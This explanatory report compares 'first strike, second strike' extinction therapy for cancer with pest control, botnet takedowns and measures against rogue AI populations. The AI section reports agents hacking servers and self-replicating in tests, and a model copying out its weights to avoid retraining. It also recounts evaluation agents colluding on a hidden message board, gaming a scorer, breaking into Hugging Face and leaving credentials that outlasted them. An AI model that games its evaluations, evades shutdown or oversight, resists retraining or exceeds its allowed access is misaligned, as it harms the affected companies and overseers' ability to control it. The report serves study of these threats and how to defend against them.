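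This is nearly the opposite of extinction therapy's advice to switch before relapse. The doctor waits for the resistant population to grow large, because only resistant bacteria are vulnerable enough for the next weak drug to eliminate. The strategy works only if resistance to one drug reduces reproduction under the other by about another 70%, on top of the drug's usual effect. It would also be risky in a tumour of billions of cells, where waiting for resistant cells to take over would give doubly resistant ones many chances to arise. At doses strong enough to stop nearly all growth, the model bacteria died out whatever the schedule.

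Hospital policies on antibiotic rotation address the spread of resistance between patients, and don't correspond to combination therapy or to a second strike against one patient's infection. Under cycling, a hospital favours one class of antibiotic for a period and then another. Under mixing, it gives different patients different drugs at the same time, but each patient may still receive only one. Beardmore, Peña-Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Antibiotic Cycling and Antibiotic Mixing*, concluded that results from nearly four million patient-days were too variable to show that either policy works.

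### Mixtures and rotations in pest control

Pest managers face a similar choice between mixing pesticides and rotating them. Integrated pest management combines several methods of control, on the principle that complementary measures are more likely to succeed than a single one. *An ecosystem framework for understanding and treating disease* applies this principle to medicine. A combination works best when each measure kills the individuals that resist the other, which requires different mechanisms of attack. Dabi and colleagues consider their result for combinations without cross-resistance consistent with pest-control research, and cite a 1985 study by Pimentel and Burgess that compared single insecticides with combinations.

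Unlike a second strike, rotation is often meant to limit resistance rather than eliminate the population. *Five rules for resistance management in the antibiotic apocalypse* explains that rotation relies mainly on resistant organisms surviving or reproducing less well than susceptible ones when a drug is absent, so that they become less common while it is out of use. This can help a farmer who expects pests to return every year, even if no treatment eliminates them. In extinction therapy, the same disadvantage can help remove cells that resist the second drug before the switch, but Patil and colleagues found that a second strike can succeed without it.

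## Evidence from laboratories and patients

Supporters of extinction therapy argue that doctors already cure childhood leukaemia this way, having found the method by trial and error. They also cite the treatment of osteosarcoma, a bone cancer. Doctors developed both treatments for other reasons, and the trials that test the strategy are small and unfinished.

### Childhood leukaemia

Acute lymphoblastic leukaemia (ALL), a cancer of immature white blood cells, accounts for about a quarter of childhood cancers. Doctors treat it in phases. The table combines the outline in *Harnessing the extinction vortex against acute lymphoblastic leukemia* with drugs from *Early post‐induction augmented therapy improves outcome in children and adolescents*, which describes a modified protocol from St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis.

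| Phase | Length | Typical drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 4–6 weeks | Vincristine, daunorubicin or doxorubicin, dexamethasone, asparaginase |
| Consolidation | Several months | Methotrexate, mercaptopurine, cyclophosphamide, etoposide |
| Maintenance | 2–3 years | Lower doses of cell-killing drugs, sometimes with immunotherapy or a return to vincristine |

The share of children treated at St. Jude who achieved long-term remission or cure rose from under 10% in 1962–1966 to over 90% in 2000–2017. In their 2019 paper, Gatenby and colleagues call induction the first strike, two rounds of intensified treatment the second and third, and maintenance the fourth.

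Treatment of acute lymphoblastic leukemia resembles extinction therapy in one respect, which is that doctors routinely treat patients who have no visible disease. Induction puts 95% of patients into complete remission, and doctors then continue treatment for more than two years. Extinction therapy requires two changes in practice, and treating patients in remission is one of them.

It is harder to say how much changing the drugs contributes. Each phase uses several drugs at once, so the record also supports combination therapy, as *Harnessing the extinction vortex* acknowledges. Some drugs are also used in more than one phase. In the modified St. Jude protocol, children start mercaptopurine late in induction, take it daily during consolidation and continue it afterwards. A leukaemia cell resistant to mercaptopurine would therefore keep that advantage through all three phases.

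Doctors begin consolidation when the child's blood counts have recovered, between days 43 and 46 in that protocol, rather than when the leukaemia is at its lowest point. The timing therefore depends largely on what the patient can tolerate. Doctors also measure how much leukaemia remains. Inaba and Pui (2021), in *Advances in the Diagnosis and Treatment of Pediatric Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia*, report that detailed tests can find one leukaemia cell among a million. For most solid tumours, doctors have no comparable way of counting the cells that survive treatment.

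Comparing the first and latest St. Jude protocols cannot isolate the effect of switching drugs, because much else changed over the same decades. Inaba and Pui attribute the improvement to better diagnosis, more effective use of conventional drugs and better supportive care. *Treatment of Pediatric Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia* adds new drugs and a policy of treating high-risk children more intensively while sparing low-risk children unnecessary side effects. Omar, Basiouny and colleagues (2022), in *St. Jude Total Therapy studies from I to XVII*, count 17 protocols between 1962 and 2017.

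Some of the improvement came from reaching cells that earlier treatment had missed. Leukaemia can survive around the brain and spinal cord, where many drugs in the bloodstream penetrate poorly. In St. Jude's Total XV study, doctors injected chemotherapy into the spinal fluid, adjusting the amount to each child's risk, and stopped using preventive radiation to the head. *Integration of Next-Generation Sequencing to Treat Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia with Targetable Lesions* reports that only 2.7% of patients relapsed in the central nervous system alone, and that 94% were alive after five years. This follows the same principle as the pest managers' rule that every animal must be at risk, which applies regardless of the order of the strikes.

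Doctors can cure acute lymphoblastic leukemia (ALL) with a long series of overlapping drug combinations, given mostly during remission. A fair test of the sequence would compare the same drugs at similar total doses on different schedules.

### Osteosarcoma

Gatenby and colleagues argue that osteosarcoma shows the same dynamics. They write that about 80% of young patients treated with surgery alone developed lethal metastases within two years, and that chemotherapy after surgery reduced that share to "as low as 10%".

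Their source for these figures is unclear. In the version published online in June 2019, the reference number leads to a prostate cancer trial. The numbering seems to be off by one, because the entry before it is a study of childhood tumours, *Outcome for Children with Metastatic Solid Tumors over the Last Four Decades* (Perkins, Shinohara and colleagues, 2014). But that study included only children whose cancer had already spread at diagnosis, so its data cannot show how often a localised osteosarcoma spreads later.

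A randomised trial provides better evidence. *The effect of adjuvant chemotherapy on relapse-free survival in patients with osteosarcoma* (1986) reports on 36 patients with no visible metastases. After surgery, half received intensive multi-drug chemotherapy and the rest were only observed. Two years later, 66% of the chemotherapy group were free of relapse, compared with 17% of the observed group. The projected six-year rates were 61% and 11%.

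The 80% figure is therefore about right, but the 10% is much too optimistic, since around a third of treated patients relapsed within two years. Results have not improved much since. *Survival and prognosis with osteosarcoma* reports that in EURAMOS-1, the largest osteosarcoma trial, 60% of patients with localised disease were alive after five years without a relapse or another major setback. An early study without a control group came close to the 2019 figure, with 32 of 35 patients free of disease, but some had been followed for only six months.

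The benefit is still large. In two such trials, patients in the control groups received chemotherapy if they relapsed (Souhami 1989, *Chemotherapy for osteosarcoma*). The trials are relevant to extinction therapy because they therefore compared treating invisible disease with waiting until it became visible. Early treatment clearly reduced relapse in both.

However, surgery was a first strike only against the main tumour. The metastases that later killed patients were already elsewhere in the body. They were small because they were young, and chemotherapy was the first treatment they faced. The trials show that drug combinations work well against small deposits of cancer, but they cannot show whether a population becomes easier to eliminate after surviving an earlier treatment.

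Gatenby and colleagues also suggest that nearly all patients have tiny metastases after surgery, and that the metastases die out by chance in about a fifth of these patients. The relapse rates fit that explanation, but they would fit equally well if those patients had no metastases after surgery.

A treatment given at the right moment can still be too weak. In *A trial of chemotherapy in patients with osteosarcoma* (1986), doctors gave patients either vincristine and methotrexate or those drugs alternating with doxorubicin. Nearly all the patients had an amputation first. Only 27% were alive after five years, and survival did not differ significantly between the two regimens. The methotrexate dose was a sixtieth of the one EURAMOS-1 later used. Souhami puts three-year survival after amputation alone at 25%, so these regimens may have helped somewhat, but they worked much less well than the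 intensive ones.

### Adding new drugs to a small remnant

EURAMOS-1 comes closer to testing a true second strike. Patients received three chemotherapy drugs before surgery, and pathologists then examined the removed tumour. If at least 10% was still alive, the response counted as poor. *Comparison of MAPIE versus MAP in patients with a poor response* describes how investigators randomly assigned these patients to continue the three drugs, either alone or with ifosfamide and etoposide added.

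Patients with a good response either continued the same drugs alone or added interferon, a protein that stimulates the immune system. Adding interferon resembles Gatenby and colleagues' idea of introducing a predator once the population is small. *Dynamic Prediction of Overall Survival for Patients with Osteosarcoma* reports that the additional treatment showed no benefit in either group in the primary analysis.

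These results count against the assumption that any new mechanism will eliminate a depleted cancer. They are weaker evidence against extinction therapy, because the patients with a poor response were not the ones it is meant for, and the investigators did not time the switch by the size of the surviving population. Many patients in the good-response group were probably already cured, which would make a benefit harder to detect. But proponents hope that treatments like interferon will work better against a remnant than against a bulky tumour, and interferon did not do so in this setting.

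Souhami had earlier questioned changing drugs after surgery when the response was poor. He thought it unwise to reserve effective drugs such as cisplatin and doxorubicin for those patients, and preferred to give everyone the most effective drugs. This is the clinical version of the argument for combination therapy.

### Trials designed to test the strategy

The Moffitt Cancer Center is running three trials based on extinction therapy. None appears to have published outcome results yet.

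| | Rhabdomyosarcoma | Prostate cancer | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry number | NCT04388839 | NCT05189457 | NCT06409390 |
| Started | December 2020 | January 2022 | August 2024 |
| Patients | 12 enrolled | 31 planned | 15 planned |
| When treatment changes | Complete response | Week 13, or after 18 weeks if PSA falls too little | After a fixed number of cycles |
| Main aim | Raise three-year event-free survival | Improve survival at three years | Test feasibility |
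| Randomised | No | No | No |
| Expected completion | July 2027 | July 2027 | April 2027 |

**Rhabdomyosarcoma.** ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Evolutionary Therapy for Rhabdomyosarcoma* describes four treatments, from which patients with newly diagnosed metastatic disease choose one with their doctors. The two-strike group receives vincristine, actinomycin D and cyclophosphamide for 12 to 42 weeks, until no disease is visible, and then vinorelbine with cyclophosphamide tablets for up to two years. A second group receives vinorelbine instead of vincristine from the start. A third starts and stops chemotherapy according to the tumour's response, to delay progression. The fourth receives conventional chemotherapy.

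Both strikes in this trial include cyclophosphamide, and vincristine and vinorelbine belong to the same family of drugs, so cross-resistance is a concern. However, vinorelbine shrinks some relapsed tumours, which suggests that resistance to vincristine does not always make tumours resistant to vinorelbine.

The trial aims to raise three-year event-free survival, meaning survival without relapse or another major setback, from 6% to 35%, according to Moffitt Cancer Center's *Evolutionary Inspired Therapy for Newly Diagnosed, Metastatic, Fusion Positive Rhabdomyosarcoma*. MedPath's *Evolutionary Therapy for Rhabdomyosarcoma* shows that the investigators originally planned to recruit 28 patients. The trial was open at 18 hospitals but had recruited 12 patients when recruitment closed. The registry record reproduced by MedPath gives July 2026 as the planned date for collecting the main results.

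If the 12 patients were divided evenly, each group would have three. If the two-strike treatment worked as hoped and 35% of patients remained event-free, there would still be a 27% chance that none of the three would. If the treatment did nothing and the true rate stayed at 6%, there would be a 17% chance that at least one would remain event-free, so results from such small groups can hardly show whether the treatment works.

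The 6% baseline is also open to question. Perkins and colleagues found that 19.5% of children diagnosed between 2000 and 2010 with metastatic alveolar rhabdomyosarcoma, broadly the type in the Moffitt trial, were alive after ten years. The two figures measure different outcomes in somewhat different patients. Even so, an event-free rate of 20% would look like a major advance over 6% but quite ordinary beside 19.5%. A control group of similar patients would settle the question, but Damon Reed, who leads the trial, told MDedge in *Adaptive therapy borrows from nature to keep rhabdomyosarcoma in check* that randomising patients between such different treatments would not be fair.

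*A phase IIa study of sequential ("first strike, second strike") therapies*, by Zhang, Gallaher and colleagues, describes a trial in men with high-risk metastatic prostate cancer that still responds to hormone therapy. In the first strike, the men receive two kinds of hormone treatment, an injected drug that shuts down testosterone production and one of abiraterone, apalutamide or enzalutamide. This phase ends at the start of week 13 if PSA has fallen by more than 90%, and otherwise lasts 18 weeks in total.

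Within three weeks, doctors add four cycles of docetaxel while continuing the injected drug. If PSA is then below 0.1 and a prostate biopsy finds no cancer, patients continue on the injected drug alone. The others receive two more cycles of docetaxel and six doses of tislelizumab, an immunotherapy drug.

The schedule has moved towards combination therapy since 2019. Gatenby and colleagues proposed abiraterone as a second strike after standard hormone therapy, but the trial gives both from the start. The trial's PSA rule also differs from switching at the nadir. In the worked example in the section on timing, switching once the tumour had shrunk by 90% was too early and cured only about 4% of patients. The trial partly avoids this problem by waiting until week 13 even if PSA falls sooner, but the nadir could come earlier or later in any given patient.

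By early 2024 the investigators had enrolled 20 men, and the trial had passed its interim check for futility, meaning that the early results were not poor enough to stop it. Passing this check gives little evidence about whether the treatment is better than the usual one. FDAAA TrialsTracker's page *A Phase IIA Study of Sequential ("First Strike, Second Strike") Therapies* listed the trial as ongoing in December 2025. The sponsor has until July 2028 to report results.

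Thirty-one patients can give only a rough estimate of survival. If 22 of them (71%) were alive at three years, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 53% to 84%. Standard treatment has also improved. The 2019 paper notes that adding other drugs to hormone therapy early has lengthened survival in large trials, so a good result could reflect the drugs rather than their order. Testing the effect of order would require comparing docetaxel given at the start with docetaxel given at week 13.

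The trial also cannot easily show a cure, because even the patients who respond best stay on the injected hormone drug, which can keep PSA very low while cancer cells survive. Doctors would have to stop the drug and follow the men for years to find out whether any were cured.

**Breast cancer.** Women with metastatic cancer that is hormone-positive and HER2-negative receive four strikes in this trial, as described by the National Cancer Institute:

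| Strike | Drugs | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Docetaxel and cyclophosphamide | 12 weeks |
| 2 | Trastuzumab deruxtecan or sacituzumab govitecan | 15 weeks |
| 3 | Capecitabine | 15 weeks |
| 4 | Fulvestrant with ribociclib or abemaciclib | 16 weeks |

The second strike uses antibodies to carry chemotherapy to the cancer cells. The fourth combines hormone therapy with a drug that blocks cell division, a type of combination that patients often receive as their first treatment. Doctors fix the number of cycles in advance, so that they change treatment when they predict each drug will have reached its peak effect. Four strikes are a sensible response to the tumour-size limit in two-strike models, although the models do not show that four would be enough.

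The trial mainly tests whether patients can complete all this treatment in about 58 weeks. MedPath's *A Pilot Study of Sequential ("First Strike, Second Strike") Therapies* lists a target of 15 patients at one hospital, and WhichTrial lists the estimated completion date. Even if side effects forced none of the 15 to stop, the true proportion who would have to stop could still be as high as 18%, so feasibility would remain uncertain. The investigators will also look for early signs of benefit and use the data to refine a mathematical model of the strategy.

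Soyano and colleagues list two further trials. One is being run at several hospitals in metastatic Ewing sarcoma, which is another cancer of bone and soft tissue. The other tests treatment intended to cure newly diagnosed metastatic HER2-positive breast cancer.

Small trials without control groups can show that a schedule is too toxic, or that patients refuse a new drug when their scans are clear. They could also provide strong evidence of a cure if several patients with a cancer that almost always returns stayed free of it for years after stopping all treatment. A modest improvement in survival would be much harder to interpret, because patients who are fit enough and willing to join such a trial often do better than average.

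### Switching on a blood test

The best randomised evidence on changing drugs before a visible relapse comes from breast cancer. Tumours release fragments of DNA into the blood, and doctors can search them for mutations that cause resistance. According to Soyano and colleagues, these tests detect worsening cancer a median of about three to six months before scans do.

In SERENA-6, a trial reported in 2025, patients were taking an aromatase inhibitor, which lowers oestrogen, and a drug that blocks cell division. Mutations in *ESR1*, the gene for the oestrogen receptor, can make a tumour resistant to aromatase inhibitors, so doctors monitored patients' blood for them. When a mutation appeared before the disease had visibly worsened, some patients switched to camizestrant, a drug that acts on the receptor itself. After 24 months, 29.7% of those who switched were alive without progression, versus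 5.4% of the comparison group. Their quality of life also took longer to deteriorate. An earlier trial, PADA-1, also found that switching on an *ESR1* mutation delayed progression.

Soyano and colleagues describe SERENA-6 as a first strike–second strike approach. Like extinction therapy, it changes drugs before a scan shows relapse, but only after a resistant population has grown large enough to release detectable DNA. Extinction therapy would change drugs earlier. SERENA-6 is closer to the rule that Dabi and colleagues simulated, in which doctors wait for a small amount of regrowth.

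Progression-free survival is also a measure that favours the early switch. A patient who keeps taking a drug to which her tumour is becoming resistant is likely to progress soon, but she can then receive another drug, and the measure ignores any benefit from it. To find out whether acting early is better than acting at relapse, investigators have to compare how long patients live, or how long the disease stays under control across both treatments. SERENA-6 is good evidence that an early switch can delay progression, but there is no sign that it cures. About 70% of the patients who switched had progressed or died within two years.

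Another breast cancer trial, SONIA, had contrasting results. Soyano and colleagues suggest that delaying drugs that block cell division does not always harm selected patients, so earlier treatment may not always bring a lasting advantage. TrialX's *Levels of Circulating Tumor DNA as a Predictive Marker for Early Switch* describes another randomised trial of switching drugs according to tumour DNA in the blood.

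### Tests in cells and animals

No published experiment appears to have tested extinction therapy's full schedule in cultured cancer cells or animals. Patil and colleagues present their model as a foundation for such experiments.

Soyano and colleagues cite laboratory studies of leukaemia in which cells evolving resistance to one drug became temporarily vulnerable to another, so switching drugs at the right time could exploit that weakness. These studies support the view that timing matters, but the vulnerability comes from a change in the resistant cells and could arise when the population is not at its smallest.

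In another experiment, mice carrying human breast tumours that resisted hormone therapy lived longer on adjustable doses of capecitabine and gemcitabine than on the maximum tolerated dose. Alternating the two drugs worked better than combining them. However, the researchers were trying to control the tumours rather than eradicate them, and did not time the alternation to a low point in tumour size.

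A direct test should be possible, because the models simulate about a million cells and a laboratory flask can hold that many. Researchers could treat identical cultures with one drug, switch groups of them to a second drug on different days, and give other groups both drugs from the start. They could count how many cultures died out on each schedule. This experiment would leave out the immune system and the side effects that limit treatment in patients, but it could show whether the predicted best time to switch exists in real cancer cells.

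### Controlling the tumour instead

When resistant cells are abundant and grow well, Patil and colleagues suggest adaptive therapy instead of extinction therapy. The doctor pauses treatment once the tumour has shrunk and resumes it when the tumour grows back to a chosen size. The pause spares sensitive cells, which hold back the resistant ones, whereas the first strike in extinction therapy is meant to destroy as many sensitive cells as possible.

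Adaptive therapy has more clinical evidence, though it is also limited. In a trial at one hospital, men whose prostate cancer no longer responded to standard hormone therapy took abiraterone on an adaptive schedule. Soyano and colleagues report a median of 27 months before the disease progressed, compared with 14 to 16 months for earlier patients on continuous treatment. The men also received 47% less of the drug. But they could enter the adaptive schedule only if their PSA had first fallen by more than half. This selected patients who responded well, which could explain some of the difference if the earlier patients did not have to meet the same condition.

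Researchers are now testing the approach in breast cancer. The National Cancer Institute's *Adaptive Therapy with Capecitabine for the Treatment of Metastatic Estrogen Receptor Positive* describes a trial in which doctors use scans and blood markers to adjust the dose. A second trial uses tumour DNA to time treatment in HER2-positive disease.

Adaptive therapy may not help every patient who cannot be cured. It works best when resistant cells grow more slowly than sensitive ones without the drug. Soyano and colleagues warn that some *ESR1* mutations may barely slow growth in the drug's absence, that some cells can switch between sensitive and resistant states, and that aggressive tumours may grow too quickly for doctors to adjust treatment in time. A tumour full of resistant cells that grow well is the hardest to eradicate and is also likely to be among the hardest to control.

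## Rogue AI populations and the measures proposed against them

Like a tumour under treatment, a rogue AI population would last only if it made new copies faster than responders shut down the old ones. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, gave the first detailed account of this threat in 2024 and called it rogue replication. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) says METR treated autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. An agent is an AI model running inside software, called a harness, that lets it carry out commands on a computer.

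### What a population would need

A copy needs the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine its behavior. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Developers of the most capable commercial models usually keep the weights on computers they control, so a rogue AI would have to steal them or use a weaker open model. Weights can also be stored unused on a disk for years at almost no cost.

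Running the model takes specialised chips. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 119 gigabytes of weights. Air and colleagues ran it on two Nvidia H100 chips, which together rent for $5 to $8 an hour. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single older A100 chip at $1 to $2 an hour. A copy of the smaller model would therefore need roughly $700 to $1,400 a month for chip rental, or a hijacked machine.

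To spread, a copy must get into another machine, move the weights and harness there, and start the model. *SOCK*, a benchmark for self-replication (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), also requires that replication can persist and work in different computing environments. Persistence matters because a copy that disappears at the next restart adds little to a population.

How fast copies must spread for the population to grow depends on how long they last. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. If responders shut down a copy as soon as they detect it, and the risk of detection is the same every day, the average copy would last about 14 days. The population would grow if each copy started more than one other in that time.

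### Tests of self-replication

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the separate skills with a set of tests called RepliBench, which includes passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing time from a cloud provider. Across 11 of the 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5%. By summer 2025, two models exceeded 60%, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new hardware and keep their access to it.

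AISI judged at the time that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row undetected. A model that cannot do all the RepliBench tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, but AISI does not claim that passing them all would guarantee success.

In 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested the whole process by telling agents to break into a server, copy a model onto it and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests. The Qwen models copied their own weights, while the Claude and GPT models copied Qwen's because they had no access to their own.

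| Model | Runs refused | Success when not refused | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 0% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 14% | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10% | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 56% | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 62% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19% | 33% | 27% |

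Qwen3.5-122B-A10B produced a working copy in only nine of 47 runs, although at least half the attempts at each step succeeded. It gained full control of the server in 30 runs and started the copying stage in 15.

Copies could also make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread in turn to machines in the United States, Finland and India. This took 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help beyond a single instruction.

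These targets were easy because Air and colleagues had given each server one simple flaw, stored its login details where an intruder could find them, and left out the defences a company would normally have. They also told the agents which machine to attack. A rogue copy would have to find its own targets, and few servers on the internet have chips powerful enough to run it. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main obstacle to self-replication in the wild.

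Their figures support that view. In another series of tests, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded at the third machine in 6% of the runs it did not refuse. At that rate, a copy would need about 17 attempts to produce one successor. If each attempt took an hour, this would take less than a day, and the copy is expected to last two weeks. Counting refusals as failures, the rate was 1.4%, so a copy would need about 70 attempts, which would take about three days. The population would grow if enough machines were as easy to enter as these.

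A model that can replicate may never try to. The agents in these tests were following instructions, and Air and colleagues say AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations. But they also cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control. A criminal or a hostile government could also release a self-replicating agent deliberately. Refusals offer little protection in that case, because anyone with an open-weight model can remove its safety training.

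Developers have given self-replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic originally listed it as a trigger for stricter safeguards but had dropped it by 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer affects whether a model can be released.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure how well its models could hack. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August technical report.

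| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5–6 | OpenAI cleans up after agents compromise an internal software server |
| 8 | Agents set up a new message board and reach the public internet |
| 11 | Agents first run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 | An alert at OpenAI reveals a separate break-in on its own systems |
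| 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face attack and begins containment |
| 23 | OpenAI staff report that all work using this family of models has stopped |
| 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version |

OpenAI gave two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, access to the agents' records. Their findings appear in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. Around 700 took part in the attack.

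Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the evaluation. They looked for ways to trick the automated scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. One agent issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and others passed work further down. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help the rest. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI to analyse the enormous volume of records, so their counts are approximate.

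The message board made each discovery available to every agent using it. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and posted them for the others. A cancer cell usually passes resistance only to its descendants, whereas one of these agents could share a way past a defence with hundreds of unrelated agents within hours.

The agents ran on OpenAI's computers, in evaluations OpenAI had started, so they were not a self-sustaining population in the wild. More agents joined the message board when OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July, and activity fell after many runs ended early on 12 July. The agents ran control programs on Hugging Face's servers, but those programs were not copies of the model.

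The intrusion weakens one reason for doubting that agents could spread, which is that Air and colleagues' agents reproduced only on undefended servers. OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, partly through previously unknown flaws, though they did not have to reproduce. Nobody appears to have demonstrated agents both reproducing and breaking in this way.

Responders were slower than the agents. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to administrator-level control across several groups of machines. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, two days after those first commands, but OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until a week later. There had been earlier warnings, including on 27 June, when OpenAI staff traced suspicious network activity to the same kind of evaluation and advised that it did not need to be stopped.

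### What each countermeasure would leave behind

Most of the proposed countermeasures are ordinary security work, and investigators already use several of them against botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Each works against only some copies.

| Measure | What it removes | What could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking credentials and accounts | Access through accounts that responders know about | Copies with other ways in, or already in control of a machine |
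| Shutting down hosts | The copies running on them | Copies on undiscovered machines, and stored weights |
| Cutting payment | Copies that rent their hardware | Copies on hijacked machines, or with money elsewhere |
| Restricting computing hardware | Mainly future growth | Copies on chips already in use, especially of small models |
| Patching exploited flaws | Further spread through those flaws | Copies already inside, or able to find other flaws |
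| Searching with defensive AI | Copies that the search finds | Copies on machines nobody monitors, or that look like ordinary AI use |
| Shutting down networks | Most communication and spread between machines | Copies still running locally, and stored weights |

**Credentials and flaws.** OpenAI's clean-up on 5 and 6 July combined several of these measures. Staff took the compromised server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they had used. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built another message board by a different method. They soon used a new flaw to get around the network controls. The clean-up could not remove anything the research model had learned. OpenAI had trained it while its agents had an unintended message board and internet access, which may have made the model more likely to look for both again.

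Some of the agents' stolen access also outlasted them. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in storage, and used them to create a new administrator credential. Revoking the old credentials would not have been enough, because anyone holding the key could issue more.

OpenAI probably had the easiest case for shutting down hosts, because it owned the computers and had launched the agents. Even so, it found another version of the model six days after staff had reported everything shut down. Copies spread across many countries would be harder to remove, because responders would need many owners and governments to cooperate.

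Open weights also make a rogue population harder to eliminate, because someone could restart it from a public download after responders had shut down every running copy. Pest managers face the same problem when people bring goats back to a cleared island. In some of Air and colleagues' tests, the agent downloaded Qwen's weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own machine.

Responders must also work out whose model they are dealing with. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the source was a key need. When Hugging Face announced the July attack, it did not know which AI model was responsible. OpenAI made the connection partly because credentials it found among the agents' files matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced.

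Cutting off payment would work best against copies that rent computers openly. Banks and cloud companies can freeze accounts and check customers' identities, but models did best at obtaining money and computing power in AISI's 2025 tests. Copies that hijack machines don't need to pay for them. During the July attack, agents used a computing environment that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal, so they needed no account of their own.

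Governments could track advanced chips and restrict who buys them. This would limit how large a rogue population could become, but it would do little about chips that copies already control. These controls also become less effective as smaller models improve. Air and colleagues note that Qwen3.6-27B fits on high-end consumer hardware, and in their tests it did as well as GPT-5.4 on the runs each attempted.

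**Searching with AI.** Hugging Face used language models to sort its security alerts, which led staff to the July break-in, according to SecurityBrief UK. Staff then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. AI made the search faster, but staff still had to use other measures to remove the intruders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company closed the flaws used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

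Hugging Face was examining its own systems, and a search across the whole internet would be much harder. Copying a model creates large file transfers and unusual activity on expensive chips, but both are routine at companies that run AI. In Air and colleagues' tests, the agents moved the weights by several methods and set up each copy differently, so a search for a fixed pattern would miss many copies.

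### RAND's assessment of last resorts

Governments might consider more drastic action if a rogue AI had already spread around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, a US research organisation, Vermeer (2025) examined three options for countering such an AI when it poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to human life or the continuity of government. Vermeer chose options that a country could in principle carry out alone and at short notice. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025), RAND found all three unreliable and likely to cause severe collateral damage.

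The most destructive option is a nuclear explosion at high altitude, which produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a wide area. The United States caused a powerful pulse in 1962 by detonating a hydrogen bomb 250 miles above the Pacific. Such an attack could destroy the machines running a rogue AI, but it would also hit the electronics that hospitals, water supplies and emergency services depend on. Copies outside the affected area or on shielded equipment would survive, as would weights on undamaged disks. Deep News also reports a risk of nuclear retaliation.

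A global internet shutdown would disrupt the systems that pass traffic between networks. This may be practically impossible because the internet has so many cables and alternative routes, according to 112.ua's *How to kill a rogue AI*. Even a successful shutdown would only isolate the copies, which could keep running wherever they had power. It would also do enormous harm to everyone else and cut responders off from many of the machines they needed to search or repair.

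The remaining option is "tool AI", specialised systems that governments would send to find and disable the rogue AI. This goes well beyond the defensive search at Hugging Face, because the tool would have to act on other people's computers. It could damage systems it mistook for the rogue AI, and it would miss copies on machines it could not reach. A program powerful enough to enter and disable computers around the world would also be dangerous if the rogue AI gained control of it.

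RAND was pessimistic about these three options in an extreme emergency. That is weak evidence about whether ordinary measures could eliminate a few hundred copies, particularly if responders found them before they spread to many owners' machines.

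## Staged and simultaneous takedowns of malicious software

Police and security companies have spent almost two decades trying to eliminate botnets. The infected machines in a botnet usually get instructions from command servers, which they find by looking up domain names. In a typical takedown, defenders seize the servers or the domains and redirect the machines to a "sinkhole", a server that records which machines connect but sends them no instructions.

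A sinkhole leaves the malicious software on the infected machines. Unless police arrest them, the operators keep their code, skills and often their customers. So a botnet can survive a takedown as a population of infected machines, or as a group of people who can build another one.

### Conficker

Conficker was a worm, a program that spreads between computers by itself. It appeared in November 2008 and exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that a third of machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. Some estimates put Conficker's peak at 15 million infected computers (Schwartz, 2011, *Conficker Group Offers Roadmap For Stopping Worm*).

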